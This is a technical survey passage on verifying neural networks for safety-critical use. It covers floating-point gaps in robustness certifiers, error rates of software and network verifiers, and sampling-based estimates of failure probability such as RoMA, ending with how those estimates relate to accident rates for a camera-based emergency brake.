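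Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates on three normally trained image classifiers. The certifier was formally verified and used exact arithmetic, but its proof assumed that the network did too. Murray found that it certified some inputs as robust even though the single-precision network classified a neighbouring input differently. These false certificates were for distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Two different images with ordinary 8-bit pixels are at least 1/255, or about 0.004, apart, so no such pair could expose these errors.

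A search around every certified test image found no false certificates at the distances researchers normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3. The search was not exhaustive, but the result is plausible because the rounding errors are tiny and most images pass the check by a comfortable margin. With 16-bit floating-point numbers, false certificates occurred at distances up to 9 × 10⁻³, which is more than one brightness step. The gap therefore matters more in the shorter number formats that suit embedded processors.

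In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) converted networks from VNN-COMP into C code and reran the known counterexamples. At least one counterexample still worked for 206 of the 208 violated properties, but none did for the other two.

These results are reassuring only if nobody has tampered with the weights. When Murray altered the weights of the same three classifiers, each lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates at the usual distances were demonstrably false. A certifier that assumes real-number arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered networks from the originals. A car maker that buys a trained network from a supplier would need another way to rule out such tampering.

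### Proving the C code instead

An ordinary software verifier could check the code that the processor runs. Such verifiers already model floating-point rounding exactly. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs, each with a property already known to be true or false. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters.

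Some properties that hold mathematically fail in the code. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of S-shaped functions that take longer to compute, never decreases as x increases. But in single precision, its computed value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 when x is about 0.000003 larger. Manino and colleagues checked 115 such properties of basic functions against every possible 32-bit input and found that 29 of them fail for at least one input.

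Each verifier had up to 900 seconds of processor time per program.

| Tool | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

Of the 225 wrong answers, 215 were false alarms, which waste time but do not put a faulty program into service. The other ten were false proofs, all from PeSCo, which reported only 34 programs as safe. Many of the false alarms arose because the tools lacked information about how the C mathematics library computes functions such as the exponential. Supplying the source code of one such library removed almost all the wrong answers from CBMC and Pinaka. With the same code, CPAChecker and PeSCo gave more wrong answers; they answered more often but were usually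 wrong.

Network size is the greater obstacle for software verifiers. On average, the tools solved 42% of the problems about single layers with two to ten inputs, but less than 10% in every category of complete networks. Manino and colleagues helped develop ESBMC, the best of the tools that made no mistakes, but ran it unmodified. In one category, ESBMC proved properties only of networks four neurons wide, which have about 70 parameters, and found only counterexamples for larger networks. CBMC solved 80 of 296 problems about controllers with 64 to 256 neurons per layer, and no other tool solved any. Network verifiers, by contrast, solve problems about the 13,000-parameter ACAS Xu networks in seconds, but they prove properties of the real-number model.

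Progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 problems and got ten wrong, while the 2026 version solved 114 and got none wrong.

### Wrong answers from network verifiers

A verifier can also contain ordinary programming mistakes, which are hard to find when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a set about vision transformers. No other tool had a counterexample, and people discovered only later that the proofs were unsound.

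In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested neural-network verifiers on problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs, while making these counterexamples hard to find with the usual searches. The networks contain 206 planted counterexamples, each to a different property, so a verifier that reports any of these properties as proved is wrong. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported 29 as proved, and α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT up to 10 each, depending on their settings. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors.

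α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both used a library that mishandled layers which average over overlapping or spaced-out windows of an image. Agreement between the two tools would therefore have been no evidence of correctness on these networks, just as independently written programs can share a fault. The library's developers have corrected the mistake. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is unknown, although its authors suspect the connection to an external solver.

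Rounding makes it harder to judge even the answers that come with a counterexample. Suppose a property covers closing speeds up to 20 metres per second and is true throughout that range, but false at 20.00001. One tool proves the property, and another submits 20.00001 as a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted small violations of the stated limits, so in principle both answers could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter check introduced in 2026. The input must now lie exactly within the limits, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed versions of the reference software:

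- If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points.
- If the output breaks it only after an allowance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted it still gets full points, but a tool that claimed a proof loses none.

The reference software also rounds, so the verdict on a borderline case can still depend on how the software computes the network's output. Fixing the software versions makes the verdict repeatable, but it may still be wrong for another processor.

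The competition results give a rough error rate for each tool. The main-track figures below show the tools with at least one penalty.

| Tool | Right answers | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 0.03% |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 0.06% |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | 0.4% |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 0.6% |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 0.9% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 3.4% |
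| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 4.0% |
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 79% |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, Bright, NNV and N2v had no penalties. These shares include both false proofs and claims of a violation without a valid counterexample. Such claims probably explain much of the figure for Agate, an unfinished tool that received no credit for any counterexample. The shares may also miss some false proofs, since a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

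Rushby's budget for a verified component allowed a probability of at most 10⁻⁵ that the tool was unsound. Even if the problems were a random sample and every error were detected, Vibecheck's 3,108 answers without a detected error would give a 99% upper bound of about 1.5 × 10⁻³ on the probability of error per answer. A bound of 10⁻⁵ at the same confidence would require about 460,000 error-free answers. An assessor who uses Rushby's figure for a network verifier is therefore relying on judgement, and the false proofs on SoundnessBench are a reason for more caution.

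### What the remedies cost

Fixed-point arithmetic represents every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, so additions are exact in any order unless they overflow. Each rounded multiplication adds an error of at most half a step. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic as a way to achieve practically sound verification. Some methods choose the number of bits for each layer and prove a bound on the total error, but Kushner and colleagues note that these methods assume fixed operating conditions and a fixed class of inputs. Using fewer bits makes the program faster but increases the error bound, so fewer properties have enough margin to still hold after the conversion.

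Murray's remedy is a certifier that allows for floating-point rounding. It starts from the gap between the winning score and a rival score, as the deployed network computes them for an image. A number L limits how fast the real-number gap can change as the image changes. The certifier accepts the image as robust within a distance ε if, for every rival,

gap − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the gap at the image, and E₂ bounds it at any other image within ε. Both are necessary because the proof converts the computed gap to the exact one, bounds the change in the exact gap between the two images, and then converts back to the computed gap at the other image. With a gap of 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the ordinary check leaves a margin of 0.5. Rounding bounds of 0.1 each reduce the margin to 0.3, so the image still passes, but it would fail with bounds of 0.3 each.

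The bounds hold for any order of additions within a neuron, so the certifier does not have to search for the worst one. The price is that it certifies fewer inputs:

| Test data | Certified, ignoring rounding in the network | Certified, allowing for rounding | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
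| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Small colour images (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The results in the last column require running the network in double precision before release, to measure how far its single-precision results differ from the double-precision ones. Murray attributes the large loss on CIFAR-10 to the data rather than the size of the network, since a network of the same design lost only 1.2 percentage points on handwritten characters. The check takes a few milliseconds per input. With 16-bit floating-point numbers, the bounds become so loose that the certifier accepts nothing. The method does not cover 8-bit integers.

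Formally verifying the certifier removes a different risk, programming mistakes like the one in the shared library. The verified certifier in which Murray found false certificates uses exact fractions, and took tens of hours to prepare the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray's version prepares the whole network in 19.5 seconds by using double precision and tracking the rounding error. A proof assistant has checked the theory behind this version, but not the roughly 2,000 lines of Python that implement it. So far, engineers have to choose between a certifier whose code is verified and one that allows for rounding in the network.

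Proof certificates, like the logs that some theorem provers write, would let a simpler program check a network verifier's reasoning. A certificate must include a justification for every case the search discarded, so it can become very long on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues note that existing versions work only with particular verifiers, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates as a longer-term goal of the competition. Checking certificates would have exposed the false proofs on SoundnessBench if the checker did not use the same faulty library. It would not show that a proof holds for the deployed network if the verifier and the checker both assumed real-number arithmetic.

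Kushner and colleagues propose running the deployed network in exact arithmetic, so that a proof about the real-number model applies directly. Their method computes the leading digits of each result first and stops once they determine the next decision. For example, when a ReLU neuron has a negative sum, the processor needs only the sign. In one example network, the first 8-bit block of digits was enough to decide about 92% of 8.9 million comparisons. Layers that pick the largest of several values sometimes needed far more blocks, up to 1,151, when two values were exactly equal.

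This method adds significant overhead in software, so Kushner and colleagues are designing a circuit for it. They also plan to triplicate the part that handles the leading digits, because radiation or an attacker can flip a bit in a processor and invalidate any proof about the program. In 2026 the software was complete but the hardware was still in development, so no one had measured how fast such a circuit would run a perception network in a car.

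## Robustness estimated by sampling

Verifiers often cannot prove local robustness for a large perception network, but testers can run almost any network on random samples. They randomly perturb an image many times and estimate how often the network's decision changes.

### The chance of a bad disturbance

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, define the probabilistic local robustness of a network N at an input x₀ as

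plr(x₀) = P(N gives x the same label as x₀),

where x is a random input within a distance δ of x₀. They count a wrong label only if the network's confidence in it exceeds a threshold, such as 60%, because a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is low. The random disturbances represent accidents such as scratches on a camera lens, not attacks. Unless they have a reason to choose otherwise, Levy and Katz treat all disturbances within the distance as equally likely.

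Suppose a small image of a pedestrian consists of 3,072 colour values, each of which may go up or down by a few steps. The network misses the pedestrian only if 30 particular values all go up. If each value is as likely to go up as down, independently of the rest, this happens with probability (1/2)³⁰, or about 10⁻⁹, so the probabilistic robustness is about 0.999999999. A complete verifier would correctly report that the network is not locally robust at this image, but testers who tried 46,050 random disturbances would have less than one chance in 20,000 of finding one that causes a miss.

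Which result matters depends on where the disturbances come from. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, links worst-case robustness to security, and the probability to safety in ordinary operation, where the risk must be acceptably low but need not be zero. An attacker who knows the network needs to raise only 30 values. Sensor noise that affects each value separately will almost never raise all 30, but low sun can do so by brightening the whole image. The figure of a billionth therefore depends on the assumed noise as well as on the network. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimator for cases where the distribution of the disturbances is unknown.

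### RoMA step by step

Counting rare failures directly takes too many samples, so Levy and Katz fit a curve instead. Their method, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), needs only the network's outputs, not its weights. For each image it works as follows:

1. Make n randomly disturbed copies of the image. Most of the experiments use 1,000.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
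3. Use the Anderson–Darling test to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution.
4. If they do not, apply the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score s by (s^λ − 1)/λ, or by ln s if λ = 0. Software chooses λ to make the scores as nearly normal as possible. If they fail the test again, stop without an answer.
5. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the scores. The area under the normal curve beyond the threshold is the estimated chance of a confident mistake.

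For one image, 10,000 copies gave scores with a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated chance of a confident mistake is about 4%. For another image, the scores became normally distributed only after a transformation with λ = 0.534. The threshold was then 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated chance of a confident mistake is about 1 in 10,000 disturbances.

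Levy and Katz tested RoMA on all 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. Fewer than 13% of the images had normally distributed scores before the transformation. With it, RoMA gave an answer for 90% of the images in one experiment, and for 82% of the runs in another that varied the size of the disturbances. The average chance of a confident mistake ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.9% for cats. Levy and Katz suggest that engineers could set a separate requirement for each category, such as a stricter one for stop signs than for parking signs.

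These averages can include only images for which RoMA gave an answer, and the network may be more fragile on the others. Levy and Katz say that testers can sometimes overcome a failure by enlarging the sample or choosing another image. But replacing the images on which RoMA fails means that the images tested are no longer a random sample.

### gRoMA and Hoeffding's inequality

Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, extend RoMA to whole categories. Their tool draws random images from a category, runs RoMA on each one the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. It also uses a different criterion, the chance that a disturbance changes the network's confidence in the category by less than a set amount, here 0.07. With 100 images per category, the averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. The aeroplane images all showed the Airbus A320-200.

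To bound the error in each average, gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the margin for an error rate measured on test images. Written as a probability, it limits the chance that the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds the true mean by t or more to

e^(−2nt²).

Levy and colleagues set t to 5 percentage points and report at most a 0.16% chance that the error is larger than t. Even if this is right, the true figure for aeroplanes could be as low as about 95%.

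The 0.16% also does not follow from the inequality, because the inequality requires limits known in advance. A robustness score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so for 100 images the formula gives e^(−0.5), or 61%. Levy and colleagues obtained 0.16% by assuming that all scores lie within five standard deviations of the mean, and they measured the standard deviation on the same images. If the network were fragile on 2% of a category's images, a sample of 100 would miss them all 13% of the time, and the measured spread would then be far too small. With limits of 0 and 1, reaching 0.16% requires about 1,300 images.

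### The comparison with exact counting

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that RoMA's results differed from exact ones by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. It names the ACAS Xu networks as examples small enough for this comparison. The original study, *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), shows that the accuracy figure and the 16 minutes come from different networks.

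*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduces the method that produces the exact results. A verifier checks whether a region of inputs is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If the region is mixed, the method halves it and checks each half the same way, then adds up the unsafe pieces. The running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs and the size of the network.

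| Network | Exact robustness | RoMA's estimate | Time, exact | Time, RoMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 2 inputs | 79.12% | 79.24% | 794 s | 487 s |
| Artificial, 2 inputs | 44.56% | 45.56% | 374 s | 458 s |
| Artificial, 2 inputs | 31.80% | 32.06% | 211 s | 466 s |
| Artificial, 5 inputs | 89.40% | 90.36% | 2,636 s | 467 s |
| Artificial, 5 inputs | 49.67% | 49.52% | 3,696 s | 486 s |
| Artificial, 5 inputs | 4.65% | 4.59% | 3,561 s | 444 s |
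| Artificial, 10 inputs | – | 22.78% | Over 24 hours | 465 s |
| ACAS Xu, five networks | – | 97.21–99.18% | Over 24 hours each | 616–915 s |

RoMA's estimates agreed with exact counting to within one percentage point on six small artificial networks. Exact counting never finished on ACAS Xu, so there was no true value to compare with. Levy and colleagues do not state how many samples RoMA used in the comparison.

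Independent evidence suggests that RoMA is probably right to within a few percentage points on ACAS Xu. Marzari and colleagues also developed a faster, randomised method, which follows one half at random after each split until the remaining piece is small enough to count. In about four hours per network, it gave 99% confidence intervals for the share of unsafe inputs on the same five networks, and all of RoMA's estimates lie inside them. For one network, the interval is 2.35% to 5.22% and RoMA's estimate is 2.79%.

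None of this tests the normal curve at small probabilities. In the six cases with a true value, between 10.6% and 95% of the inputs were unsafe. Counting failures among 10,000 random inputs, without fitting a curve, would come within one percentage point of the truth about 95% of the time. An error of a hundredth of a percentage point would look very small in the table, but it is 100,000 times as large as a target of 10⁻⁹.

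The same applies to a test with typing errors, in which a language model classified sentences as positive or negative. The scores were not normal even after the transformation, yet the estimate of 94.44% was close to the exact 94.61%. Levy and Perl find this encouraging, but more than 5% of the typing errors changed the decision, so the estimate did not depend on a distant tail of the distribution.

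### A certificate for 10⁻⁹

Levy and Perl propose certifying a system in two stages. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and specifies the disturbances that the system must withstand. The developer then uses RoMA and gRoMA to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability, and the system passes if this bound does not exceed the acceptable probability. An advantage of this division is that the authority has to make the value judgement openly, before anyone sees the test results.

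Their example is an emergency brake that detects pedestrians with a camera. The limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour, shared among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. Levy and Perl say that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the necessary sample size in advance for 99% confidence, but they do not give the result. Setting e^(−2nt²) = 0.01 and t = 10⁻⁹ gives

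n = ln 100 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many samples because it has to hold for every possible failure rate, including rates near one half, where results vary most. The zero-failure bound needs only 4.6 × 10⁹ samples, if none fails. At 10,000 images a second, the zero-failure test would take about five days and the Hoeffding test about seven million years. To support a claim about pedestrians in general, the samples also have to be independent images, because disturbed copies of one photograph are evidence about that photograph only.

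A developer with a smaller sample has to rely on the fitted curve. On a normal curve, one value in a billion lies more than six standard deviations above the mean, while the highest value in a sample of 1,000 typically lies only about 3.2 above it. The normality test, which Levy and Katz argue guarantees sound results, can check the curve only where there are data. Suppose the scores follow the curve perfectly, except that one disturbance in a million makes the network confidently report an empty road. A sample of 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of including such a disturbance, and without one RoMA could report a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ when the true value is 10⁻⁶.

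In the slope-stability study *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026), a lognormal curve fitted to the bulk of a sample gave a failure probability of 2.4 × 10⁻³. Samples concentrated near failure gave 9.1 × 10⁻⁴, so the curve was already too high by a factor of 2.7 at a probability of about one in a thousand. RoMA fits the same kind of curve when λ = 0. An overestimate of failure is on the safe side, but another network or slope could produce an underestimate.

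In the earlier paper *DEM*, Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024) count how many altered copies of an input keep their label, rather than fitting a curve. They do this because, in their view, current statistical tools cannot determine the distribution of adversarial inputs, which are slightly altered inputs that the network gets wrong.

Two problems would remain even with enough samples. First, gRoMA examines only images that the network classifies correctly, so a pedestrian it misses in an undisturbed image does not count as a failure. Second, the limit is a rate per hour, whereas RoMA estimates a probability per disturbed image.

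Levy and Perl acknowledge several limits themselves. Sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic region, "falsely certifying an unsafe system". Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative that it may reject systems that are safe enough, and the certificate does not apply to disturbances outside the agreed set. They offer two fallbacks for scores that fail the normality test:

- The developer can narrow the set of disturbances until the scores pass, and declare the rest uncertified. For a brake, the excluded part might be the strongest glare.
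- The developer can count the failures exactly. This took more than a day on networks with 300 neurons, so it is not an option for a camera network.

The paper calls its braking example a proof of concept and reports no sample size, test run or measured probability for it. The proposal therefore gives no evidence that any network meets a limit of 10⁻⁹.

### Other routes to a probability

Several other methods combine sampling and proof in different proportions.

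| Method | What is proved | What is estimated | What is assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoMA | Nothing | Chance of a confident mistake | The scores follow the fitted curve beyond the data |
| Rare-event simulation | Each failure found is real | Failure probability | The search reaches every important failure region |
| Randomised smoothing | No disturbance within a certain distance changes the majority vote, if the estimated vote share is right | Vote share | The product uses the majority vote |
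| Probabilistic verification | Limits on the probability of a safe output | Nothing | The input distribution is right, and the verifier is sound for the deployed network |

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses rare-event simulation to estimate a tiny probability of failure by splitting it into a product of larger ones. The method measures how close an input is to failure by subtracting the score of the right label from the highest score among the wrong labels. The difference reaches zero when the decision changes.

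The method starts with 10,000 random disturbances and keeps the tenth that come closest to failure. It copies these until there are 10,000 again, then gives each copy 1,000 small random moves, rejecting any move that takes it further from failure than the furthest disturbance kept. It then keeps the closest tenth of the new set and repeats the process. If a tenth of the samples fail in the ninth round, the estimate is 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹. This takes fewer than 100 million runs of the network, compared with 4.6 billion for the zero-failure bound.

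Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties with known answers. The method found violations of all 172 properties that can be violated, typically in about three seconds each. Plain random sampling with ten billion samples found no violation for eight of them. The method also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where its results agreed with those of plain sampling.

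When the method finds no failure, it stops at a chosen minimum probability and reports zero, which does not prove that failure is impossible. The estimate also depends on how well the random moves explore the space. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, warn that samples can become trapped in one region when failures occur in several, and propose a variant that keeps samples in several directions. For a brake, a search that drifted towards failures caused by glare might miss those caused by scratches. *SCARCE* (2026) learns its measure of closeness to failure from known failures. When failures are rare, its errors come mainly from harmless inputs that appear close to failure.

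Importance sampling draws most of its samples from areas where failures are likely and weights them to correct for this. Knowing where to sample is difficult. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) applies the method to a digit classifier with only two layers of 20 neurons, and still reports a "huge" number of points around which the sampler would have to concentrate its samples. If the sampler misses a failure region, the estimate may be too low with no sign of a problem.

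**Randomised smoothing.** This method adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the network's answers. As Zhao points out, it uses random noise to establish a worst-case guarantee, not a failure probability. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, no disturbance smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the vote. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the label "pedestrian", p is at least 0.9995 with 99% confidence. With σ = 0.25, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, the guaranteed distance is about 0.83. That is enough to shift all 3,072 values of a small image by nearly four steps out of 255.

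This method also uses a normal curve, but only to describe the noise that the engineers generate, so it does not have to assume that the network's scores follow one. The drawback is that the guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original network, so a car relying on it would have to run the network on every noisy copy. With 1,000 copies per image and ten images a second, that is 10,000 runs a second.

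**Sampling inside a verifier.** Verifiers that use linear bounds need a range for the input to every neuron, and the calculated ranges are often much too wide. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) replaces them with ranges estimated from random samples. By a classical result, 4,603 samples give 99% confidence that at most one input in 1,000 produces a value above the highest observed, the same number the zero-failure formula gives.

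The result does not limit how far those few inputs exceed the observed value, so the method adds an estimate from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. In the experiments, the method certified disturbances up to 2.26 times as large as randomised smoothing did. But its 99% confidence depends partly on a statistical model of values that nobody has observed, so it gives weaker assurance than a proof.

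*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability of a safe output when the inputs follow a known normal distribution. The method divides the input space into boxes and uses a verifier to identify those that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability of the safe boxes is the lower bound, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is the upper bound. The difference between the bounds is the total probability of the undecided boxes. Random samples help to decide where to divide the space, and a poor sample widens the interval but leaves the bounds valid.

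On nine ACAS Xu networks, the intervals were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide, and each took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes to compute. Under the assumed distribution, the probability of an unsafe output is between 0 and 1.5% for one network and between 2.8% and 7.7% for another, so the method proved that the second network violates the property.

These limits are still far too wide for a target of 10⁻⁹. Li and colleagues stopped dividing a box once its probability fell below 10⁻⁵, but proving that the target is met would require the undecided and unsafe boxes to have a combined probability below 10⁻⁹. The number of boxes can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and even a small camera image has thousands. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs instead of five, the intervals were between 8 and 65 percentage points wide.

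## From robustness to a failure rate in operation

A camera network's robustness and test accuracy are not enough to determine how often it will cause an accident. Robustness does not require correct answers. For example, a network that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly robust. Test accuracy measures the fraction of images classified correctly, while a safety target limits dangerous events per hour or per demand. Test accuracy also weights each kind of image by its share of the test set, which may differ from its share of the images the camera sees on the road.

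### From wrong images to dangerous events

An emergency brake like SMIRK processes ten images a second, so a network that classifies 99.9% of them correctly still makes 36 errors an hour. How many of these errors are dangerous depends on the rest of the system.

Most systems track objects across several images, which removes isolated errors. Suppose all 36 errors are false alarms, and the system brakes only after detecting a pedestrian in three consecutive images. If the errors are independent, the probability that three in a row begin at a given image is 10⁻⁹, which gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ false brake activations an hour.

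But consecutive images look alike. If the image after a wrong one is also wrong 90% of the time, the 36 errors an hour form about 3.6 runs, averaging ten images each. Of these runs, 81% last at least three images, so the brake receives 2.9 false alarms an hour. That is about 81,000 times as many as with independent errors at the same accuracy per image.

Many of these false alarms would be harmless, because SMIRK uses the network only when the radar has detected something less than four seconds away. If one false alarm in 1,000 meets this condition, ghost braking occurs 2.9 × 10⁻³ times an hour. If another car is following too closely in one of every 50 such cases, dangerous events occur about 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour. Developers have to measure these fractions on the false alarms themselves. A metal sign may both produce a radar echo and look like a pedestrian to the camera, so radar detections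 may be far more common during false alarms than in ordinary driving.

For missed pedestrians, accuracy per image is even less informative. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared from 70 km/h stops in about 24 metres, or 1.2 seconds' travel at that speed. Of the 40 images in the last four seconds, 28 therefore arrive in time. Compare two hypothetical networks that both find the pedestrian in 99.9% of images:

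- One misses every pedestrian in a random 0.1% of images. It misses all 28 images with a probability of 10⁻⁸⁴.
- The other misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in every image and never misses the rest. Its probability of failure on demand is 10⁻³.

Testers can tell these networks apart only by counting pedestrians instead of images. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, do this by defining an input as the image in which an object first appears, so that they can treat inputs as independent. Salako and Muhammad count every decision of a monitoring classifier, and concede that these decisions are at best approximately independent. In their invented log, six successive decisions concern traffic ahead as the distance shrinks from 24.6 to 20.9 metres, and two of them are wrong.

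### Adding up the cells

Dong and colleagues also propose a way to combine robustness estimates with the operational profile. The result is the probability of misclassification per random input, or pmi, which corresponds to the pfd of ordinary software. If Opᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls into cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies a random input from that cell, then

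pmi = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ, summed over all cells.

The procedure for a problem with few inputs is as follows:

1. Find the smallest distance between data points with different labels, and divide the input space into cells smaller than that. Every cell should then have a single true label.
2. Estimate each Opᵢ from data that represent real use. A standard method, kernel density estimation, spreads a little probability around each recorded input and adds up the results.
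3. Label each cell from the data points inside it. If it contains none, run the network on random inputs from the cell and adopt its most common answer. If it contains points with different labels, set λᵢ to 1.
4. Estimate the remaining λᵢ by sampling within each cell.
5. Multiply, add up, and combine the uncertainties into an upper confidence bound.

As a hypothetical example, take three cells that each contain only images of a pedestrian. (Real cells would be far smaller.)

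| Cell | Probability in use | Misclassification probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full daylight | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Dusk | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Low sun | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00050 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00068 |

Low sun occurs in 1% of the inputs and causes 74% of the failures. An unweighted average of the three misclassification probabilities would be 1.7%, 25 times too high.

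For independent estimates, the variance of each product is

λ² × Var(Op) + Op² × Var(λ) + Var(Op) × Var(λ).

If the standard error is 0.005 for the low-sun cell's probability in use and 0.01 for its misclassification probability, the standard error of the total is about 0.00027, ignoring the other two cells. The 97.5% upper bound is then 0.00068 + 1.96 × 0.00027, or about 0.0012. More than 80% of the total's variance comes from uncertainty about how often the sun is low, so further tests of the network would hardly improve the bound.

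Dong and colleagues tried the procedure on three artificial data sets, each a set of points in a square. One came from a Siemens Mobility challenge, in which the two labels can stand for red and green traffic lights.

| Data set | Cells | Test error | Plain average over cells | Estimated pmi | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
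| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In the Siemens data, inputs are most common near the boundary between the labels, where the network makes most of its mistakes. This is why the weighted estimate is higher than the plain average.

The test errors are 1.5 to 10 times higher than the estimates, even though the bounds look very precise. The procedure assumes that its data represent the operational profile. If the test points also represent it, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the pmi, and the two figures should roughly agree. Dong and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that these networks are robust.

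A less comfortable explanation is that, in a cell without data, step 3 treats the network's most common answer as correct. If the network misses the pedestrian in 95% of low-sun images, its most common answer is "no pedestrian", and the procedure records a misclassification probability of 5% instead of 95%. The gap is widest for the sparse data, where one would expect the most empty cells. The upper bound does not account for this error, because it treats the errors in different cells as independent, and independent errors almost cancel over 62,500 cells. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the network's most common answer is a strong assumption where the network performs really badly, and suggest paying people to label such regions.

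### Estimating a profile for images

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, so the space of such images has too many cells to examine them all. Dong and colleagues instead train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They estimate the profile in the compressed space, which has 8 dimensions for handwritten digits and 16 for CIFAR-10. Each point in this space gives a clean image, and its cell consists of versions of that image with random changes to the pixels. They draw a random sample of these cells, estimate the misclassification probability in each by rare-event simulation, and take a weighted average.

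They compared normal training with adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to mislead it.

| Data and training | Test error | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Digits, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the normally trained network has a lower test error but a much higher pmi. The pmi figures assume that every colour value varies uniformly by up to a tenth of its range, or about 25 brightness steps, which is a lot for a working camera in daylight. A developer who expects less noise would get a lower pmi for the same network and might prefer the normally trained one.

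The shortcuts needed for images also affect the result. An earlier version of the method, published in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), examined only the cells with the highest estimated probability. For a digit classifier with the same training and test errors, it gave a pmi of 3.65%, 77 times the later estimate. An assessor would need to know which figure is closer to the truth before using either in a safety case.

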